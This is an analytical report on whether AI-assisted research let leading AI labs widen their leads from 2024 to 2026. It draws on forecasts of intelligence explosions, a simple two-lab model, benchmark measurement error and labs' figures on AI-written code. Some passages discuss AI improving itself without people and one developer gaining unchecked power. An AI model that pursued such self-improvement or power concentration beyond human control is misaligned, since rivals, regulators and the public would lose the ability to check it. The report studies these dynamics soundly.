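# Has AI-assisted research widened the gaps between frontier AI labs? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

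## The hypothesis and the period that tests it

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose best AI models are among the most capable available. They use their own models to help build the next ones. According to the lead amplification hypothesis, this practice favours whichever lab is already ahead, because its better models speed up its research, which then produces still better models and widens the lead. The opposing view is that ideas, people and tools move between developers fast enough that they all speed up together and the gaps between them stay about the same.

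Before 2024, AI did too little of the labs' work for anyone to test either view. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading labs went from using tools that complete a line of code to using agents that write most of the code. If better models do widen a lab's lead, the effect should have begun to show by 2026.

### How labs build a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large file of adjustable numbers called weights. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts text from the internet well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, many in mathematics and coding, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that more computing power gives smoothly better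 results. He added that labs keep finding "compute multipliers", changes that reach the same result with less computing power. Small multipliers of about 1.2 times are found often, and one of about 10 times is found once in a while.

Much of a lab's daily work goes into searching for such changes. A researcher has an idea about the network's structure, its data or the training method. An engineer codes it, and the team tests it on a small model and extrapolates from the result to a large one. Ideas that pass this test go into the main training run, which can take months. The lab then measures what the finished model can do, and staff often work with it before the public can.

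Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision, can do some parts of AI research much better than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) arranges the work as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Its findings come from a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. At that time AI helped most with engineering, the bottom rung. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made alone. Labs also used models to filter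 training data and grade other models' answers, work that people used to do. Toner, Beers and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs, so any opinion about AI's research judgement rested on testimony.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

The feedback loop is an old idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was comparing machines with people, while *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, repeatedly compares one developer with its rivals.

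In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI could automate AI research, because reading papers, having ideas, implementing experiments and interpreting results can all be done on a computer. Better algorithms were already cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. He estimates that millions of automated researchers might fit a decade of that progress into one year. The bottleneck he takes most seriously is computing power for experiments, since a million extra researchers would still share the same chips. He argues that they would write fewer bugs and choose their experiments better, and so get at least ten times more out of each chip. If progress sped up this much, he writes in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly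 human-level systems from far stronger ones.

That is a claim about full automation. Aschenbrenner forecast smaller gains at first: work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026/27, progress at least 3 times faster a year later, and 10 times faster only in 2028/29. He also accepted that, short of full automation, human researchers would remain a major bottleneck and the gain in pace would be relatively small. A small effect by 2026 would therefore not refute the strong version of the theory. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he did expect "far more divergence ahead" between labs, but he attributed it to secrecy. The leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, so each would keep its own discoveries. Secrecy can widen gaps without AI-assisted research, and the two causes would look alike on a chart of model scores.

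Work at Forethought, a research organisation, analysed the feedback loop more rigorously. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI that had fully automated AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. From past data they judged that software had improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which favours acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% for ten or more.

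Those are estimates of pace, and inferring gaps from them takes another step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company uses its AI for AI research while its rivals trail by three to nine months. If the leader triples its pace and a rival repeats every move exactly six months later, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain as much progress as 18 months did at the old pace. The delay itself grows only if the rival is also slower to repeat the moves because its own models are worse, and lead amplification in the full sense requires this second effect.

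Amodei applied the idea to nations. He argued that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. In his account, the lead comes from hardware, and self-improvement only preserves it. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last.

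Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a looser claim about companies in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), a podcast interview published that April. He said large language models will not commoditise, meaning they will not become interchangeable. Few people are better placed to know, though the head of a leading lab also gains if investors and recruits believe it. Lead amplification could keep models different, but so could secrecy or unequal spending. By August the leading group looked less settled. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported a restructuring after model delays and a string of high-profile departures, and TechCentral, in *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026), described Google as trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lead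 amplification would make a lab that slips a little slip further, but delays and departures can do that too.

### Why a lead might not last

Aschenbrenner also supplies much of the case against durable leads. An algorithmic secret can be short enough to pass on in a conversation, and in 2024 thousands of people across the labs knew the important ones. Situational Awareness includes a second-hand report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. A rival could catch up even faster by stealing the weights of an automated researcher, which would let it start its own feedback loop at once, however far behind it had been. Large leads have also closed before. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead of Google, but about a year and a half later, Aschenbrenner observes, Google was a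 serious competitor.

New methods can also narrow the gaps between labs. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, every lab had only begun to scale up the method, so a little spending brought large gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek essentially replicated the result within months. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass as spending rose. But if new methods keep arriving, there will be more crossover points, and AI that speeds up research may bring them sooner.

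Another objection to the feedback loop is that every model a lab releases gives its competitors part of its research advantage. Suppose a lab builds three generations of a model, each of which helps to build the next, and then sells access to the third. A rival that never built the first two can use the third to help build a fourth, without having paid for the research that led to it. The rival might use the model as a coding agent, or train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

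A leading lab can respond by keeping its best model internal for longer, selling a weaker version, or hiding what competitors would most want to copy. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed users its final answers but not the reasoning that led to them. A lab can also forbid competitors to train on its model's outputs in the terms of sale, although such a ban may be hard to enforce. Even with equal access, the lab that made a model may get more out of it than outsiders do. Its researchers know where the model is strong and where it fails, as Toner and colleagues point out, and they tailor new models to their own kind of work. The dispute therefore depends largely on how long the best model stays internal and how much of its usefulness for research an outsider can buy on the day of release.

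### A break, or ordinary tooling

The argument about leads rests on an argument about automation. Some people at the CSET workshop saw AI-assisted research as the first turn of Good's loop. Others saw it as useful and soon universal, like the move from paper to spreadsheets or from machine code to modern programming languages. The participants came from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society, and Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. The report describes four such pictures, each with a different consequence for the gaps between labs.

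In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and its boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold, so a small head start would matter enormously. In the "fizzle" picture, automation spreads just as far, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, so capability levels off and followers have time to catch up. A third picture borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. This strongly protects followers, as an invented example shows. If coding takes 40% of a project's time, an agent that codes ten times faster cuts the project to 64% of its original length, while a rival's agent that codes five times faster cuts it to 68%. The leader's research is only about 6% faster, even though its agent codes twice as fast as the rival's.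 In the last picture, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so the scarce resource is researchers, who can change employers.

The workshop found that evidence might not settle the debate in advance, because both sides can fit the same results to their views. Models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while an enthusiast could blame poor software around the model and expect a quick fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the enthusiast expects this to speed up the automation of the rest, and the sceptic replies that the easy ones went first. Whether the gaps between labs widened from 2024 to 2026 is a narrower question, and answering it doesn't require knowing how far automation will go.

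### One powerful developer or several

If a lead in AI helps a lab extend that lead, a single company or country could come to control the most capable AI, even though several started close together. Rivals, regulators and customers would be less and less able to check its power. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the gap between the models companies have internally and those the public can use, and so increase the imbalance of power between leading companies and everyone else. Policies would then fail if they assumed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stay close behind the best closed ones.

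A close race has its own dangers. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead, argues that a developer with a two-year lead could spend six months checking that its systems are safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. A widening gap can therefore look like a concentration of power or like time for caution, depending on who holds the lead and what they do with it. If the labs speed up together instead, none of them gains that time, and there is less time overall.

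### Three phases and two measures

The period falls into three phases, whose boundaries are rough because labs did not all change their habits at once. In 2024, the code-completion phase, tools proposed the next few lines of code and programmers accepted or rejected them. Early coding agents followed in 2025 and could take on a whole task under close supervision. That July, Anthropic reported that new data scientists were giving its agent, Claude Code, an entire codebase to help them learn their way around it, and that its security engineers traced some faults three times as fast. In 2026, the phase of heavy agent use, AI came to write most of the code at the leading labs. In a statement that July, reprinted in the newsletter of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, AI company staff wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

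If lead amplification is occurring, its effect should be weakest in the first phase and strongest in the third. Gaps that were already widening in 2024 would suggest another cause. The effect should also lag behind the use of agents, because the results of an experiment that an agent speeds up in the autumn may not reach a finished model until the following spring.

Comparing labs over time requires a common scale. Single benchmarks work poorly because models soon reach the top scores and developers don't all report the same benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI statistically combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that do well on harder benchmarks get a higher ECI, and two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

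There are then two ways to measure the distance between two developers. The score gap is the difference between their best models in ECI points on a given date. The time lag is the number of months after the leader that the follower reaches the same score. When Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older", he was estimating a time lag. One measure can change while the other stays the same. If both developers gain one point a month and the follower is six months behind, the score gap is six points. If both later gain two points a month and the follower stays six months behind, the score gap grows to twelve.

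## What each hypothesis predicts, in numbers

A simple mathematical model can give rough estimates of how strong the feedback must be before a lead grows, and how large the effect must be before anyone could see it. The model is our own illustration, not taken from published work, and we chose its numbers to make the arithmetic easy. It includes only two forces: better AI models speed up a lab's research, and knowledge leaks to the lab behind.

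### A model with two labs

Let C be the distance of a lab's best model above some baseline on the ECI, in points. Each lab progresses at

pace = r × (1 + k × C)

where r is the pace at the baseline, in points a year, and k is the extra research speed that comes with each further point of capability. With k = 0.04, a lab 5 points above the baseline moves 20% faster than it did there, and a lab 25 points above it moves twice as fast.

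The follower also benefits from spillover, the movement of ideas, methods or staff from one developer to another. Spillover adds s × gap points a year to the follower's score, where s is the catch-up rate and "gap" is the score gap. If s is 1, a follower 5 points behind gains 5 points a year on top of the gains from its own research.

Subtracting the follower's pace from the leader's gives the speed at which the gap changes. The baseline pace r is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

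change in gap = (rk − s) × gap

The gap widens only if rk is larger than s, meaning the research speed gained per point of capability outweighs catch-up. Because the gap changes in proportion to its size, it grows or shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e^(rk − s) each year.

If r is 15 points a year, close to the pace that analysts measured before late 2025, and k is 0.04, then rk is 0.6. The follower starts at the baseline and the leader starts 5 points above it. Without catch-up, the gap after a year is 5 × e^0.6, or about 9 points. With catch-up at s = 1, it is 5 × e^−0.4, or about 3.4 points. The leader's lead shrinks in the second case even though its models speed up its research just as much as in the first.

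Nobody knows k or s well. A rough guess at k can start from Anthropic, whose research METR, an outside evaluation group, examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had lately risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which would turn 15 points a year into about 29. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. If all of that speed-up arrived within one year, while the models gained 29 points, k would be about 0.024, and a catch-up rate above 0.36 would be enough to close the gap. The 1.7 figure rests partly on a guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused, so this estimate of k gives little more than its order of magnitude.

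### Points and months

Without catch-up, a lab's pace in this model depends only on its own score, so the follower retraces the leader's path at a fixed delay. In the example, that delay is 3.6 months, the time the leader needed to climb its first 5 points. A year later, the follower is 20.6 points above the baseline and the leader is 29.7 points above it. The score gap has nearly doubled to 9.1 points, but the follower is still 3.6 months behind.

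A widening score gap does not by itself show a growing time lag, because the same lag produces a larger gap when scores rise faster. A four-month lag equals 5 points when scores rise 15 points a year, and nearly 10 when they rise 29.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. With weak catch-up (s = 0.3), the gap in the example grows from 5 points to 6.7 over the year, while the lag shrinks from 3.6 months to 2.6.

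Whether the lag grows depends on a comparison across time: the follower's pace now against the leader's pace when it passed the same score. For each month that goes by, the lag changes by

1 − (follower's pace now ÷ leader's pace then)

months. A leader can move twice as fast as its follower today without any change in the lag, provided the follower matches the pace the leader had at that point. More computing power could break the pattern. If the leader passed a given score at 18 points a year because it had more chips, and the follower passes it at 15, the lag grows by two months a year.

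The lag also depends on whether the leader keeps its best model for internal use. Suppose the follower can buy that model on the day it exists and gets as much research out of it as the leader does. Both labs then move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 5 points and the lag in the example falls from 3.6 months to 1.9 within a year. If the leader withholds the model, the follower moves only as fast as the leader did at the same score, and the lag stops falling. For the lag to grow, the withheld model must help research more than you would expect from the leader's public scores, perhaps because staff have tuned it to their own code and experiments. A follower that reaches the same public score then has worse tools than the leader had.

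The length of a lag also depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. The score gap was 8 points under either definition. That gap implies that the leaders gain 24 points a year if the lag is four months, but only 16 if it is six, so two analysts who define the lag differently could also disagree about the leaders' pace.

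### How large an effect would show

ECI scores are uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The interval extends about 3 points below the score and nearly 8 above it, and other recent models have similar intervals. Using the smaller figure, if each score has an independent error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

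If two labs start level, and one improves at a base pace of 15 points a year while the other is 10% faster, the gap grows by 1.5 points a year and takes almost three years to exceed the error. An advantage that small would not show in the record from 2024 to 2026, especially since labs used agents heavily only in the last of those years. If the faster lab instead moves at 1.9 times the base pace, the gap grows by 13.5 points a year and exceeds the error in just under four months. With a full year of data, the smallest detectable advantage is about 28%.

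Real conditions are less favourable. Labs do not start level, so a test for widening has to compare the gap at two dates, which involves four scores and an error of 6 points. The large difference then takes more than five months to detect, and the smallest advantage detectable after a year rises to 40%. The intervals also extend further above the estimates than below them, so the follower's true score may be well above its estimate. With 3 points of error on the leader and nearly 8 on the follower, the large difference would take about seven months to detect even if the labs had started level.

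However, the errors are partly shared. Most models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, and a quirk in how the index weighs one benchmark can push two models' scores in the same direction. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling the benchmark results many times, refitting the whole index each time, and comparing two models within the same refit. It estimates the average gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is narrower than the interval around a typical single model's score. Averaging over many days probably also narrows the interval.

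In the two-lab model without catch-up, the gap grew by about 4 points in a year, less than the 6-point error in measuring a change. The growth would take about 16 months to exceed that error. Feedback strong enough to nearly double a lead within a year could therefore go undetected for that year, and a gap that looks flat through 2026 would be evidence only against larger effects.

Releases also add noise, because public scores rise in steps. If two identical labs each gain 15 points a year and release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, the lead changes hands every two months. Each new leader leads by 2.5 points on public scores, although neither lab is meaningfully ahead. At 29 points a year, the lead is almost 5 points. A single launch is therefore weak evidence of divergence, and an average over several releases is a better guide.

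### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula. If the part that gets faster took a fraction p of the original time and now goes n times as fast, the whole job goes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

times as fast. Let coding take half of a research project. Coding twice as fast makes the project 1.33 times as fast, coding four times as fast makes it 1.6 times as fast, and eight times gives 1.78. Even instant coding only doubles the speed, because the other half still has to happen.

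A leader's advantage shrinks along the same curve. Suppose each generation of models doubles coding speed, and the leader's model is always one generation ahead of its rival's. When the leader codes four times as fast as an unaided programmer and the rival twice as fast, the leader's research is 20% faster than the rival's. When the leader codes eight times as fast and the rival four times, the advantage is 11%, and at sixteen and eight times it is 6%. If AI sped up only coding, k in the two-lab model would therefore fall as models improved, and amplification would weaken.

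The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but it may change, because researchers who can produce code quickly can write tools and run tests that they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this does not mean that research output rose eightfold. But the increase is also hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If non-coding work had taken half the time and nothing could replace it, code output could at most have doubled, a point raised in the discussion of Kwa's argument. Either coding took at least seven eighths of the time, or staff found ways around the non-coding work, or much of the new code is longer or less valuable. Assuming that each line is as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had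 more than doubled researchers' output, and noted that colleagues disagreed.

Economists have a less restrictive formula, in which extra labour can partly make up for scarce equipment. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research, with AI as the labour and chips as the equipment. In one of its settings, the two have equal weight and the substitution parameter is −0.2. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour then makes software progress 1.4 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the speedup approaches 32 times.

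The size of the predicted lead depends heavily on the formula. If the leader has ten times its original labour and the rival has five times, the leader progresses 32% faster by this formula, but only 9% faster under Amdahl's law if labour accounted for half the original time. After a year, the larger advantage would be near the limit of what the ECI can measure, and the smaller one would be within its margin of error. The formula also helps explain why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity. With chips held fixed, that acceleration would require about three times the labour.

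A fuller treatment is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It separates three things that "AI does the research" runs together:

- Coding, done by people and AI, turns ideas into experiments that can run.
- Experiment compute is the stock of chips on which those experiments run.
- Research taste is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

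Coding and experiment compute determine how many experiments a lab runs, and taste determines how much it learns from each. Multiplying the two gives the lab's research effort, which improves its software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute produce more capable models, which then take over more of the coding and improve the lab's taste.

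The model follows this loop through three stages. The first ends with an "Automated Coder", which can replace a project's whole coding staff. The second ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Further gains in coding matter less and less because the lab runs short of chips for experiments. Better taste still helps, since choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. But taste alone might not sustain an acceleration. With median settings, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before, although doublings get quicker in 38% of the simulations.

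These distinctions changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Its earlier model had inadvertently assumed that if AI doubled research speed, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. The group moved its forecast for full coding automation about two years later, mainly because it corrected this mistake and lowered its estimates of how much AI helps early on. Accounting for experiment compute added roughly another year. The two-lab model also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so it is biased toward amplification.

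The more cautious version has since underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. Its most aggressive forecast, from August 2026, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November, but Lifland and colleagues then inferred that level for Anthropic. They suspect that some settings or parts of the structure are wrong but could not determine which. The division into three inputs is still useful for thinking about labs' leads. A rival can buy a good coding agent, and chips depend on money and supply, so an advantage that compounds through AI would have to come increasingly from research taste.

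### The predictions side by side

Common acceleration predicts a different pattern from amplification. Suppose all labs speed up on the same date, from 15 points a year to 29, because they share a new method or use the same tools. A 5-point gap stays at 5 points, but the follower's lag falls from four months to about two once the follower is passing scores that the leader reached at the new pace.

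Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three of them, including the ECI, had accelerated compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward. Reasoning models, which several labs built, appear to have caused this earlier acceleration. For those three measures, two separate straight lines predicted unseen data better than the other curves tried, including one that keeps getting steeper. A feedback loop should eventually produce a steepening curve like that, while a new method shared across labs produces a step.

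Delayed adoption can look like amplification if a chart ends too early. If the follower adopts the new method four months after the leader, the gap grows from 5 points to nearly 10 in those four months and then stops growing. Only continued widening, after followers have had time to copy the change, would distinguish amplification from delay.

Release intervals are the weakest of the four signs. A lab whose research speeds up can launch models more often, or keep its schedule and make each model a bigger improvement, so intervals should be read together with the number of points gained per release. The months needed to train each new system also limit how often a lab can launch a wholly new model. Eth and Davidson name this training time as one of the two main obstacles to runaway progress, along with limited compute for experiments.

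| Hypothesis | Pace | Score gap | Time lag | Release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead amplification | Rises first and most at the leader, and keeps rising | Widens, by more each year | Steady if followers retrace the leader's path; grows if the leader has more compute or better private tools | Shorten most at the leader, or its models improve by larger steps |
| Common acceleration | Rises at all labs by a similar factor, at about the same time | Roughly constant; widens for a while if followers adopt the change late | Shortens, by about half if the pace doubles; steady if followers adopt the change late | Shorten at all labs, or all their models improve by larger steps |
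| No acceleration | Constant | Constant, or narrowing with catch-up | Constant, or shortening with catch-up | Unchanged for steps of the same size |

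## What labs report about AI-written code and staff output

Labs have disclosed more about code output than about any other part of their research, though code output alone is not enough to test either hypothesis. Since 2024, several companies have said what share of their code AI writes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added figures on how much work their agents do and how much more their staff produce. Lead amplification requires the leader's staff to gain more from AI than a rival's staff, so a large and lasting difference in these figures would be early evidence for it.

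### Shares of AI-written code

Google has the longest public record. On an earnings call in October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026 he put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

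Some companies outside the leading group report similar shares. Baidu, the Chinese search company behind the Ernie models, said in April 2024 that its coding assistant generated 27% of its new code. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, said in February 2026 that its new M2.5 model wrote 80% of the code newly added to its codebase. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed in April 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects.

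| Date | Company | AI's share | Code counted | Reviewer | Omitted or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Baidu | 27% | New code each day | Not specified | Kind of code |
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | All new code | Engineers | How much was only line completion |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code | Engineers | Text copied from chatbots may be missing |
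| April 2025 | Google | Over 30% | Checked-in code that involved accepted AI suggestions | Engineers | How much of each change AI wrote |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in some projects | Not specified | All other projects; a spoken estimate |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | All new code | Engineers | Share at Google DeepMind alone |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 80% | Newly committed code | Not specified | Kind of code |
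| April 2026 | Google | 75% | All new code | Engineers | Share at Google DeepMind alone |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Engineers and an automated Claude reviewer | Scripts, experimental code and some untracked Claude lines |

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare. In June 2024, a post on Google's research blog put AI's share of code at 50%, twice what Pichai reported four months later. The post divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the number they either accepted or typed by hand, ignoring pasted text. A programmer who lets the tool finish every line can reach 50% by this measure while still deciding what each line does. Of Google's later figures, only the 50% and the 75% are clearly comparable with each other, because Pichai gave them together.

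Google's share of AI-written code also covers the whole company. Most of its engineers work on products such as search, advertising and phones, so the share could rise a lot without any change in how Google DeepMind trains its models. Anthropic is much smaller and builds little besides its models and the products around them, so its share more closely reflects the use of AI in model development.

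The labs also differ in who reviews AI-written code. Google says that engineers approve it. At Anthropic, an engineer directs and reviews Claude's work, and a separate automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

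OpenAI has tended to report adoption and output instead of the share of its code written by AI. In October 2025 it said that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they merged 70% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code and can contain one line or thousands. Meta told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. In April 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had predicted that AI would do perhaps half of the development work within a year, but the output figure can't be used to check this because it doesn't measure AI's share of the work. xAI and DeepSeek appear to have published no figure for the share of their code written by AI.

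### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025, Amodei forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The forecast was wrong about software in general. The six months ended in September 2025, and that autumn AI was writing only 50% of the code even at Google, which builds its own frontier models.

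Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic, but whether it had depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code, much of which staff may use once and throw away. By a stricter measure, Claude's share of lines merged to production was above 80% in May 2026, eight months after the forecast window closed. That figure is probably too low, because the tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically. Amodei was therefore right about the direction of his own lab and roughly right about its timing if scripts and experimental code count, but he was early about everyone else.

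### Eight times the code

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is the fullest account any lab has published of its staff's output. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen eightfold, the increase Kwa analysed.

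Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for lines written, so they have little reason to pad the count. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

The two headline figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of an output eight times as large, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more by hand than before, and one employee quoted in the essay hadn't written any code for about five months. The gaps in tracking and the automatically generated files are a likelier explanation, in which case Claude's real share was well above 80%. At 87.5%, engineers would be writing as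 much by hand as in 2024, and at any higher share they would be writing less.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened without Claude, so it did not save four years of anyone's time. The fixes had some value, though probably much less than four years of an engineer's salary, and line counts do not measure that value.

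Writing code faster has moved the bottleneck to review, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic reports that people now struggle to check code as fast as Claude produces it, and that staff have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. To exclude work like the 800 fixes, the question covered only the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

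That is half the increase in lines of code, which suggests that respondents did not simply equate code with output. Anthropic still expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and that METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also says that calibrated answers are hard to get from surveys of this kind. The respondents were also judging their own employer's product, and none had recently done the same work without it.

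No other lab has asked the same question, so the poll gives a rough upper figure for one company but can't be used to measure differences between companies. If every lab had asked it, a smaller overestimate would matter little, because the bias might cancel out in a comparison.

Anthropic also has a Claude model read the record of each staff Claude Code session and mark it successful if the agent clearly finished the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take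 two to three days. The success rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so engineers will push it up as they learn which tasks suit an agent.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

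These factors depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is more useful, since all of them started from the same code. It shows large progress within a year on a narrow kind of task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Such tasks are on the lower rungs of the ladder of research work that Toner and colleagues describe.

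In a more ambitious project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, but they took 800 cumulative hours, about ten times what two people work in a week. The computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

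Judgement about what to try next is the hardest thing to measure. To test it, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed different Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

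A score of 51% is weak because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the model beat known mistakes only about half the time. A footnote reports that on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions fell into one of these two groups, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would match researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were mistakes, and researchers presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same method, but it shows improvement only at catching researchers' errors.

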